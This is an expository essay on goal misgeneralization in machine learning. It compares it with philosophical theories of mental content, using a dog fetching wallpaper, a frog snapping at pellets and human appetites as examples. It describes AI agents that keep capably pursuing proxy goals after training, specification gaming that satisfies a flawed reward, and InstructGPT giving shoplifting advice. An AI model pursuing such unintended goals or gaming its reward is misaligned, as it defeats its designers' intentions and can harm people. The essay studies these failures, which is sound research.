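# Goal misgeneralization: misrepresenting the intended goal or accurately pursuing a different one

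## What goal misgeneralization is and two ways of describing it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system does well at the task its designers train it for but, when conditions change, skilfully pursues something they did not intend. The name and the first published experiments date from 2022, although informal discussion of the worry goes back at least to 2016.

Such a failure can be described in two ways. The system may have the goal its designers wanted but be wrong about what counts as reaching it, or it may have a different goal and be making no mistake. Choosing between these descriptions requires saying what the system's goal is about, and philosophers have argued for decades over what makes an inner state, in an animal or a machine, about one thing rather than another.

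Most of the experiments come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that takes in what the system observes and returns an action. The designers choose a function that scores what the system does. This score is the reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the conditions in training and in use, and a system working under the changed conditions is off-distribution.

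For example, a dog's owner might give it a biscuit whenever it brings in the newspaper from the doorstep. For a year, the newspaper is the only rolled object left there. Then a courier leaves a roll of wallpaper, and the dog brings that to its owner too. The dog's habits are the policy, the biscuit is the reward and the wallpaper is the distribution shift. The rolled shape is a proxy, meaning something that coincides with the intended goal in training but not later.

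### Capability failure and flawed rewards

If the dog had turned in circles on the mat when it met the strange parcel, nobody would have said it had the wrong goal, only that it had stopped working. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this a capability generalization failure. It describes such failures as less dangerous than goal misgeneralization, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

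*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the skilled kind in a small grid world, where an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. The agent can also pick up shields, and a collision while it is shielded destroys both the shield and the monster. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful, and then ran it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it points. A second agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on the full 200.

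The two kinds of failure are harder to distinguish outside such toy worlds. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to call a tumour malignant when there is a ruler in the picture. A hospital would simply consider it bad at classifying tumours, even though it may be very good at detecting rulers. Later researchers have tried to settle such cases by measurement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports agents' scores on both the true goal and the proxy, which was not used in training, and includes scores on levels where the same behaviour achieves both goals. If an agent does well on those levels, but elsewhere does worse on the true goal while still scoring on the proxy, incapacity is a poor explanation. The method requires a proxy that someone can write down. This was difficult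 in one of the environments, so the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying instead.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who gets good homework marks by copying. If the owner had given biscuits for paper of any sort, a dog that brought in junk mail to get them would be gaming the specification. The dog gets no biscuits for the wallpaper. Langosco and colleagues use reward to tell the two failures apart. In specification gaming, the unwanted behaviour scores high on a flawed reward, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward that trained it, which was correct but left more than one goal open.

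Applying the test requires knowing what feedback the model received. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected misgeneralization because they guessed that the model had trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer is always good. But the people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues did not settle whether this was a case of misgeneralization.

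### The definitions of 2022

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet "appears to optimize a different reward". They also give a formal definition, based on whether the agent's path looks more like that of a goal-seeker or of a mechanism with no goal. They use "goal" to mean goal-directed behaviour, and for their purposes it is enough that some plausible proxy fits what the agent does.

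Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, and they built it from two notions. A system is capable of a task in a setting if its developers could tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training from scratch. They call this definition of capability provisional. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing that task well without further tuning. They took this second notion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

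The two definitions can conflict. Suppose no amount of training could teach the dog to tell newsprint from wallpaper. Its behavior would still count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

Neither definition specifies what the goal is about. "Appears to optimize" describes how the behaviour looks from outside, and Shah and colleagues state that their definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal". This is sensible for researchers who want to count failures without first settling a dispute in the philosophy of mind, but it means that an experiment does not favour one description over the other merely by meeting either definition. Current usage mixes the two descriptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains goal misgeneralisation as a model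 drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data", which sounds like a mistake, but also treats it as one way in which models acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions, which sounds like a difference of aims.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define goal misgeneralization more exactly. The agent does as well as possible on the training objective under every training condition, but under new conditions it does as well as possible on some other objective and very badly on the original. They attribute this to what they call goal-environment ambiguity, where two objectives have exactly the same best policies throughout training. They prove that if the two objectives diverge substantially outside training, and the training method may produce any agent that does best in training, then it may produce one that pursues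 the wrong objective under new conditions. The proof shows that this is possible, but how often it happens depends on which solutions a given network and training method tend to find.

### Three objectives and two senses of "goal"

Shah and colleagues, following earlier work by Ortega and others, separate three things that the word "objective" can pick out. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, here the intended goal. The design objective is the scoring function they actually use, here the training objective. The revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system does, here the behavioural goal. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the intended goal and the training objective, and goal misgeneralization from a gap between the training objective and the behavioural goal. (Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective". This does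 no harm in a game where the designers have written down exactly what they want.)

Behavioural goals are relative to a setting, and several usually fit the same behaviour. During the year of newspapers, the dog's behaviour fits "bring the newspaper", "bring the roll" and "bring whatever is on the step". When the dog brings the wallpaper, that rules out the first goal, but the other two still fit. Seeing whether it would bring a milk bottle would help to choose between them. None of this behaviour shows whether the dog has anything in its head that represents newspapers or rolls.

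The word "goal" is also ambiguous. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes target states from success metrics. A target state is a state of the world the agent's actions aim at. For a dog fetching a newspaper, it might be the newspaper lying at its owner's feet. A success metric is the quantity the agent uses to rank states, which for the dog might be something like expected pleasure. The author later clarified that "success" means success from the agent's own point of view, not that of whoever is trying to align it.

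The dog's metric can stay the same while its target departs from the state its owner wanted. The fact that it was working for biscuits all along therefore doesn't show that it has the goal its owner gave it. Dogs also keep learning, so a few mornings without a biscuit may correct this one's target. A neural network usually stops learning when training ends and then runs with whatever targets it has acquired. The dispute over misrepresented and different goals is about those targets.

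### How a goal could misrepresent

A state has content when it is about something. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites a condition from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a theory is about beliefs and desires only if the states it postulates are "semantically evaluable", meaning that we can ask whether the world matches their content. This question takes a different form for beliefs than for desires.

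Beliefs and perceptions are indicator states, which can be accurate or inaccurate. If the dog sees the wallpaper as a newspaper, its perception is inaccurate. Desires are goal states, which can be satisfied or unsatisfied. If the dog wants the newspaper and it does not come, the desire is unsatisfied, but it isn't false and doesn't need correcting. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while a desire moves its owner to make the world match it.

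So a goal cannot be false, but an agent can misrepresent by applying a goal state to something that does not fit the state's content. An agent applies a goal state when it takes some object or outcome to satisfy the goal. The dog therefore misrepresents its goal only if it has a goal state that is already about newspapers and treats the wallpaper as satisfying it. If its goal state is only about rolled paper, the dog makes no error, because the wallpaper is a roll of paper.

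So the dog's state can already be about newspapers only if something other than its present choices makes it so, since the dog now chooses every roll it meets. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents this as Fodor's disjunction problem. If a state is about whatever causes it, the dog's state is about newspapers or other rolls, and it can never be wrong. Theories of content are largely attempts to find what else determines what a state is about, for example what the system is set up to do with the state.

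### Four readings of the dog

On the misrepresentation reading, the dog's goal is about newspapers. It mistook the wallpaper for a newspaper because its way of recognising newspapers is crude, so it failed by the standard of its own goal.

On the different-goal reading, the dog's goal is about rolled paper. It wanted a roll and fetched one. The disappointment is all the owner's.

On the false-belief reading, the dog wants the newspaper and can recognize one, but it wrongly believes that whatever lies on the step in the morning has the newspaper inside, so it brings the parcel in. The dog is mistaken about how to get what it wants, and it can discover this for itself. When the wrapping comes off, it drops the wallpaper and goes back to the door.

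The dog may also have no goal. In that case, it goes out when the door opens, closes its jaws on the first long thing it meets, and walks to the kitchen, with each step triggering the next. The description "fetching rolls" fits this sequence very well, even though no state of the dog is about rolls, newspapers, or fetching.

A test can distinguish some of these readings. Suppose the owner lays the newspaper flat on the step, next to an unwrapped roll of wallpaper. The dog with the false belief takes the newspaper, while the dog that misrepresents newspapers and the dog that wants rolls both take the wallpaper. The last two would make the same choice in any such test, because the two readings differ over whether the choice is an error, and the dog's behaviour doesn't show that. If anything separates them, it will be a fact about the dog's history, its inner organisation, or the owner's say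 over what it was supposed to bring.

Even the false-belief reading is harder to test than the dog example suggests. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, describes a study of professional tennis servers. If analysts assume they know what the servers want, presumably to win, they can infer what each server believes about the effect of serving left or right. If they instead assume that a player's beliefs are correct, they can infer what the player wants. A wrong assumption can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly and show up only in bad predictions about new situations. Similarly, someone who assumes that the dog wants newspapers will conclude that it has a false belief, while someone who assumes that it has no false beliefs will conclude that it wants rolls.

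Watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine what it wants if it plans well, but may fail if it plans badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that nobody can infer a reward function from behaviour without assumptions about how the agent plans, and observing the agent in many tasks need not help. We make such assumptions about dogs without noticing, because we know roughly how dogs work, but they are much less secure for an unfamiliar neural network.

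Friedl and colleagues separate the false-belief and different-goal readings by using one causal model for the actual environment, another for the environment as the agent believes it to be, and a separate objective. But they assume that both models contain the same variables and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. A dog that has only the category "roll", while its owner distinguishes "newspaper" from "wallpaper", violates the first assumption. The misrepresentation reading involves this kind of mismatch, which they call ontology mismatch and leave to future work.

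Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the published examples established only "behavioral or functional goal misgeneralization", because observers could see what the systems did but not what goal, if any, they had learned. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, took much the same view in an interview that Hadshar quotes. She said researchers may describe such a system as having learned a mistaken goal, but they can't conclude that it has one, since it may only be following a bad rule of thumb. Hadshar also mentions the reply that the distinction may not matter for a sufficiently capable system, because a system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in every practical sense. That reply is fair about the danger, but it leaves open whether someone trying to repair the system should look for a bad goal, a bad recogniser, a false belief or a habit.

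## The frog that snaps at pellets

Philosophers have tested most theories of content using the example of a frog catching flies. The facts come from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), a study of the signals a leopard frog's eye sends to its brain.

A frog hunts by sight and will starve surrounded by food that does not move. It leaps at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. Lettvin and colleagues remark that "any moving small object" can fool it. They held a frog still in front of a metal hemisphere, slid small objects around the inside with magnets, and recorded from fibres of the optic nerve. One group of fibres responds to small, dark objects with a curved outline that move into view. Such a fibre responds well to a large dark square that enters its part of the visual field corner first, but not to one that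 enters edge first. The fibre did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

In the example philosophers usually give, someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it as readily as at a fly. Either the frog mistook the pellet for food, or it correctly saw a small, dark, moving thing and snapped at it, as it always does at such things.

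Both descriptions already appear in the 1959 paper. Lettvin and colleagues take a fibre to measure whatever quality in a stimulus excites it most, which in this case is something like being small, dark and moving. A pellet has that quality, so the fibre is measuring it correctly. But they also say they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", which would make the response to a pellet an error.

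The case has the same structure as goal misgeneralization. The pond corresponds to training, the pellet to a new condition, and a fly's small, dark appearance to a proxy for food. However, nobody designed the frog, so the nearest thing to an intended goal is whatever its ancestors' eyes did that helped them survive. The frog's signal is also an indicator state rather than a goal state, though this difference matters less than it might because the signal directly triggers a snap. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that some simple states both describe the world and direct action. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, and the frog's signal looks like a good candidate.

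### Information and the disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a state means that a fly is present if flies, and only flies, cause it. This theory runs into the disjunction problem, as it did with the dog and the wallpaper. Once a pellet has set off the frog's signal, the signal can mean only "fly or pellet", and if the frog then snaps at a passing leaf, the content grows to "fly or pellet or leaf". The frog can't be wrong, because anything that sets off the signal becomes part of what it means.

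Replacing causes with statistics does not help explain error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. But her visual states still vary with the positions of things as reliably as anyone else's, so they carry just as much information. Someone who equates representing with carrying information therefore has no grounds for calling her states mistaken. Baker and colleagues note that this usage is fairly common and useful in machine learning, but that researchers who want to attribute errors need something more.

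### The function of indicating

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to add what was missing. In 1981 he had defined a very strict kind of information-carrying, which he later called indication. A state indicates a condition only if the condition really holds and the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions:

P(condition | state) = 1

Nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, since a state that occurs without the condition doesn't indicate it at all. In his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation", Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things often fail to perform their functions, but they still have them. We can call a fuel gauge with a stuck needle wrong because its function is still to indicate how much petrol is in the tank.

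The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) recounts how Dretske tested the idea on bacteria. Certain marine bacteria live in mud without oxygen and carry tiny magnets that steer them down to it by turning them towards magnetic north. Anyone who holds a bar magnet in the right place can lead them upwards to their deaths. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this is a mistake only if the magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free water is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so accurately. The history of the species supports both descriptions, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

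Dretske concluded that creatures this simple give no clear case of misrepresentation. He argued that a creature's state can be about something distant only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. Suppose an animal first finds food by its look, then learns to find it by smell, and later by the sound of a feeding bell. No fixed list of looks, smells and sounds covers everything that might come to trigger the animal's state, so food is a better candidate for what the state is about. If the frog's prey detector is inborn and can detect prey in only one way, then on this view its signal has no determinate content, and snapping at a pellet is not a clear mistake.

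If misrepresentation requires learning, inborn perception can never be inaccurate. This seems odd, since much of animal perception is probably inborn. Dretske appears to have given up the general requirement by 1988, although he still thought that learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds a deeper tension in Dretske's approach. If a state must correlate perfectly with its object during learning, its content is clear enough, but real learners never meet that standard because they make mistakes throughout training. Allowing a looser correlation leaves too many candidates, since the state correlates to some degree with many things. For example, the state that guides a bird's pecking might correlate with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark specks, all of which also correlated with the rewards that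 shaped the bird's behaviour.

### What produces the signal and what uses it

Dretske's proposal belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain a state's content by the function of that state, or of the system that makes or uses it. In most of these theories, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function, so the account allows for malfunction.

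Theories in this family differ on which part of the animal determines what the signal means. Karen Neander chose the part that produces the signal. On her account, a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A system responds to something, in her sense, when that thing causes it to do something. Small, dark, moving things cause the frog's visual system to produce its signal, and selection favoured this response because such things were often nourishing. But the frog's eye is not sensitive to nourishment itself, and would react the same way to a small, dark, moving thing with no food value. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog had, so the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog represents the pellet correctly.

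Neander had to explain why the signal is not about the light that strikes the retina, since the visual system responds to that too. She answered that selection favoured responding to the light because it was a means of responding to the object, but not the reverse.

Millikan gives more weight to the part that uses the signal. In her terms, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another, and look down at a third. The monkeys that hear a call are its consumers, and the call is true exactly when their response would suit their survival. The first call is true when there is a leopard, the second when there is an eagle, and the third when there is a snake.

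In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue. This machinery spread among ancestral frogs because it fed them. In Millikan's theory, the signal means whatever it had to correspond to in order to explain that success, which was food. A small, dark, moving thing with no nourishment in it would not have helped, and neither would the pattern of light on the retina. The food did not have to be a fly, because an edible beetle would have done as well. So the signal means "frog food here, now", and the frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

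Millikan's theory does not require the signal to be reliable. Signals only had to coincide with food often enough to benefit the frogs that acted on them. This is an advantage over Dretske's strict indication, under which a single false alarm can mean that the signal does not indicate food.

### Too much content, or the wrong kind

Critics have replied that Millikan's theory implies a more specific content than "frog food". An infected fly may kill the frog that eats it, and a nearby crow may catch the frog as it lunges. On the occasions that helped ancestral frogs, the food was uninfected and no crow struck. Neander argued that the theory therefore gives the signal an absurdly detailed content, something like "food that is not infected, with no crow about".

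Millikan's answer appeals to the signal's producer, the visual system. The signal could have such specific content only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that match it. That would require something in the light reaching the eye to carry information about infections and crows, and she says nothing does. Her answer requires the light from a passing fly to carry information about food but not about disease, which is plausible in a pond where most small moving things are edible and sick flies look like healthy ones. It also makes the content depend partly on what the eye can pick up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this departs from her original theory.

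Paul Pietroski's 1992 objection is harder to answer. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that produces a certain brain state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them out of the valley, where predators called snorf hunt at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would happily approach a pack of them if someone planted a red flag there. Pietroski thinks it obvious that these kimu see red, and Neander's theory implies the same.

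Millikan accepts the strange result. She replies that a state need not represent the property that causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never think of anything as food, since nobody can see nutritional value. This shows that some states may represent hidden properties, but not that the kimu's state is one of them. Carolyn Price, who defends a similar theory, adds that avoiding snorf explains the climb better than a liking for red does. But people often climb hills to look at sunrises, so this doesn't seem decisive either.

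### Properties that always occur together

Fodor used the frog to argue against teleosemantics as a whole. Suppose that in some pond every fly is small, dark and moving, and everything small, dark and moving is a fly. Any frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark moving things, with the same effect on its survival. We can then say equally well that its detector has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small dark moving things, and selection gives no reason to prefer either description. Snapping at a pellet is an error under the first description but not under the second. If the content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained content by facts about nature.

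One reply uses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated in 1984 with a toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes and partitions whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, and no others are. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because the balls fell through the holes by being small and their colour made no difference. Two properties can always occur together even when only one of them causes the outcome.

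In Fodor's pond, being a fly seems to be like being green, in that it did no causal work. A certain look triggered the frogs' tongues and the insects' nourishment fed them, and neither depended on the insects' species. The distinction therefore gives some reason to discard "fly". But it doesn't help us choose between the look and the nourishment, since both did causal work in feeding the frogs.

This difficulty remains even where the properties do not always coincide. Neander gives the example of an altered form of haemoglobin in a population of antelopes. It raised their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture and so became healthier and better at escaping predators. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. A theory of content has to specify which link in such a chain determines content. Neander chooses the link to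 which the producer is sensitive, and Millikan chooses the link that explains the consumer's success. Each gives a definite answer, so Fodor's charge that teleosemantics can give none is too strong. But biology alone doesn't seem to settle the choice between them.

Neander appealed to neuroscience to decide between the accounts. Scientists who explain how animals see generally assume that vision represents surface features first, then uses them to represent deeper properties such as edibility. Her account of the frog fits this pattern. On Millikan's account, the early visual signal represents edibility and no surface features. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) also tests Millikan's theory against scientific explanations instead of intuitions, and finds that it fails.

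This is a better way to argue than comparing intuitions about frogs. It seems to me to favour Neander when applied to early vision, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole animal.

Explaining why the frog keeps snapping, generation after generation, eventually requires mentioning food, and the two kinds of explanation may need different contents.

Experiments on frogs do not settle whether the frog represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". Baker and colleagues discuss studies that purport to show that frogs hunt cardboard cutouts as they hunt worms, as long as the cutouts have the right shape and movement. If frogs do this, they use only the features that worms and cutouts share. Neander and Millikan can both accept this, because they agree about what triggers the snap. Baker and colleagues describe the question as still under debate, more than sixty years after the first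 recordings.

Millikan's *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024) complains that the large literature on the frog has spread a simplistic picture of her position. Others have proposed new answers. Nicholas Agar combines the two main contents into "small, dark, moving frog food", so snapping at a pellet is an error again. Manolo Martínez returns to "fly", arguing that belonging to a natural kind explains why things with that look are so often nourishing. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that no existing account solves the problem, and offers a version of teleosemantics based on explanation. Withrington's *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) proposes a "causal-behavioral" version.

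Bergman (2021) instead accepts that the frog's signal has no fully determinate content. If he is right, it is neither true nor false that the frog misrepresented the pellet. He compares this indeterminacy to vagueness, which is mild and familiar, and sees good reasons to think that it does not spread to human beliefs and desires. His view has the merit of explaining why able philosophers have disagreed about the frog for so long.

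### Theories that do without history

Suppose that particles in a swamp collide by accident and form an exact copy of a living frog. (In Donald Davidson's original example, the copy is of Davidson.) The copy frog snaps at flies and pellets like any other frog. But it has no ancestors, so on the usual account of functions, its parts have no functions and its signals aren't about anything. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken, much as people before modern chemistry might have been wrong to think there could be water without H2O.

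Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, avoids the problem by using present dependencies between causes. Suppose horses normally cause a certain state, and a cow sometimes causes it on a dark night, but only because it looks like a horse. If horses did not cause the state, cows would not either, but if better lighting stopped cows from causing it, horses still would. Because the dependence runs only one way, the state means "horse", and it is an error when a cow causes it.

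Under Fodor's theory, whether the pellet is a mistake depends on which dependence we pick. The theory concerns how the frog works now, and the frog responds to flies and pellets alike because they are small, dark and moving. If it stopped responding to that look, it would ignore both. If flies turned white, it would ignore flies and go on snapping at pellets. Applied this way, the theory implies that the signal means "small, dark, moving thing" and the pellet is no mistake. Some philosophers say instead that frogs respond to pellets only because they respond to flies, and not the reverse, so the signal means "fly" and the pellet is a mistake. That is persuasive as history, but not as an account of how the frog works now.

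An animal that learns from prediction errors compares what it expected with what it then perceives, and revises its states when the two differ. On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state represents whatever this process reliably tends to make it track better over time. For instance, someone who bites into a wax apple may notice that something is wrong and become better at telling apples from wax. On this theory, the error is hers because she can detect it, and her state was about apples even when wax caused it because her own corrections were leading her towards apples.

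A frog could plausibly be credited with the content "food" if it spat out pellets and gradually came to snap only at edible things, but not if it kept snapping at pellets all its life. Buckner thinks that modest contents tied to appearances seem most promising for animals with very inflexible learning, such as frogs. He reserves his own theory for more flexible learners, and allows that simpler kinds of content may come from natural selection or conditioning. So snapping at a pellet is probably not a mistake for the frog, although the same behaviour could be a mistake in an animal able to learn from it.

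### Misrepresenting and malfunctioning

One objection to Neander's account is that it leaves too little room for error, since a frog with a stomach full of lead has clearly failed at something. Part of her answer is the distinction in the title of her 1995 paper on the frog, *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning*. A part malfunctions when it cannot do its own job, and a state misrepresents when it occurs and the world does not fit its content. An animal can also fail to get what it needs without either happening, because success usually depends on its surroundings too. If drought kills the high pasture, the antelopes starve even though their haemoglobin works properly.

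The frog with the pellet is in a similar position. Its eye responded to a small, dark, moving thing, and its tongue hit that target, which was a lead pellet. On Neander's theory, the frog's visual system neither malfunctioned nor misrepresented the pellet. By contrast, a frog with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs. Its visual system is malfunctioning, and its signal is also false, because a hand is not a small, dark, fly-like thing.

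Malfunction and misrepresentation can occur separately. A frog with an injured tongue may see a fly correctly and still miss it, which is a malfunction without a misrepresentation. A colour-contrast illusion can make a grey patch look red to a person with healthy eyes. Under Neander's theory, that is a misrepresentation, even though nothing in the person has malfunctioned.

Millikan treats the pellet case like the illusion. The frog's signal is false, but its eye and tongue work properly. She and Neander therefore agree that the frog is healthy and disagree only about whether it misrepresents the pellet.

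The table gives the verdict of each theory on a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet.

| Theory | Content of the frog's signal | Verdict on the pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Simple informational theory | Whatever sets the signal off, pellets included | No error is possible |
| Dretske's function of indicating (1986) | Nothing determinate, if the frog cannot learn new ways of detecting food | No clear error |
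| Neander's producer-based teleosemantics | Small, dark, moving thing | Accurate |
| Millikan's consumer-based teleosemantics | Frog food | Error |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | "Fly" if the response to pellets depends on the response to flies; "small, dark, moving thing" if both depend on the look | Error in the first case, accurate in the second |
| Buckner's forward-looking theory | Probably an appearance, if the frog cannot learn from its mistakes | Probably accurate |

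## Human appetites and what evolution selected them for

Desires, unlike perceptions, cannot be accurate or inaccurate. So when someone acts on an appetite and gets no biological benefit from it, it is not obvious that anyone has made a mistake.

An artificially sweetened cola triggers the same receptors on the tongue as sugar but contains almost no energy. People presumably like sweet things because the ones our ancestors ate, such as fruit and honey, contained energy. On Millikan's theory, the taste signal is about something like energy-rich food, so it is false when the cola triggers it. On Neander's theory, the signal is about whatever chemical feature the receptors respond to, and it is accurate because the sweetener has that feature. If Millikan is right, taste misrepresents the cola even to a drinker who has read the label and believes nothing false, just as a straight stick in water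 looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

Suppose a couple have sex using a condom. Both know what it does, so they aren't misperceiving anything or acting on a false belief. They wanted sex and had it, so their desire seems to be satisfied too. People have this desire largely because ancestors who had it left more descendants, but this couple don't conceive and would be alarmed if they did.

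Other people are wrong about how to get what they want. A diabetic with low blood sugar may pick up a sugar-free cola by mistake, and a woman hoping for a child may not know that her partner has had a vasectomy. Both would change their plans once they learned the facts. Telling the couple that they won't conceive wouldn't change their plans, because they bought the condom to avoid conceiving.

The couple therefore seem to fit the different-goal reading, assuming their desire is for sex itself. If it is really for reproduction, it goes unsatisfied every time they have sex, and they never notice.

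### Reinforcement, satisfaction and pleasure

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske bases his account of desire on learning within a single life. Water reinforces a rat's lever-pressing when the rat is thirsty, but not when it has drunk its fill. In his view, thirst is a desire for water because it is the state that makes water reinforcing.

By this standard, the desire for sex is not about reproduction. Birth comes about nine months after sex, much too late to reinforce it, and couples who use contraception keep having sex even though no child follows. It is less clear whether the desire is about intercourse or pleasure. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, cite a distinction between rewards, the objects or events that make an animal come back for more, and the reward signals that neurons produce in its brain. The desire is about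 intercourse if the event is the reinforcer, and about something closer to pleasure if the signal is. Dretske's account of thirst favours the event, since he says that thirst is for water and not for the relief it brings.

*Content, intention, and explanation* objects that Dretske's theory does not adequately explain long sequences of behaviour, even if it explains single actions. Months of courtship might be an example, since many of the steps make sense only as means to a goal.

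Another approach is to ask what would satisfy the desire. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1921 that a desire is for whatever ends the restless behaviour it causes. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that, on this view, if a punch in the stomach took away his appetite for an apple, then he had wanted the punch. Similarly, a cold shower may end sexual desire without being what anyone desired. One repair is to require that the result also reinforce the behaviour that led to it, which a punch does not do. On this revised account, sexual desire is for intercourse, or perhaps pleasure. Conception is irrelevant, since a couple who conceive feel no more satisfied that night than a couple who don't.

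Some evidence supports the pleasure reading. Singh and colleagues mention that animals with no unmet needs will work enthusiastically for electrical brain stimulation, and that animals eat food with no apparent benefit to their bodies. But most people who want sex would not accept an electrode as the same thing. Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions, but that the kinds of desire tied to pleasure are quite distinct from goal states. If so, pleasure could explain why the couple choose sex without being their goal. In the terms used earlier for the dog, pleasure would be the success metric and intercourse the target state.

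### The effects that selection favoured

Teleosemantic theories base the content of a desire on earlier history. Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, holds that what would satisfy a desire is the effect it is biologically designed to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this design may come from natural selection or individual learning. If it comes from learning, the effect is one that rewarded the person in the recent past, so a desire for ice cream can have a function although no prehistoric human ate any. Papineau then defines the content of beliefs in terms of desires. A belief is true if the actions it prompts would satisfy the desires behind them, so a mistake about what people desire would lead to a mistake about what they believe.

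Millikan treats desires as representations that direct behaviour. On her account, a desire is about the result that the systems acting on it have the function of producing. Both philosophers' accounts risk implying that the desire for sex is about reproduction, since that is why selection favoured it. Millikan's verdict on the kimu, the creatures who climb hills to see red and so escape the snorf, increases this risk. If the kimu's state is about avoiding the snorf because avoiding the snorf made the mutation spread, it is hard to see why sexual desire is not about having children.

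The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that we cannot infer what an animal is trying to do from why selection favoured a trait. They wrote in 1992 that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", where fitness means success in passing on genes. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and fit its behaviour to it. Selection can only preserve mechanisms that worked in the past. The wiki's example is a person who eats too many calories and too few micronutrients. If taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, this person might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

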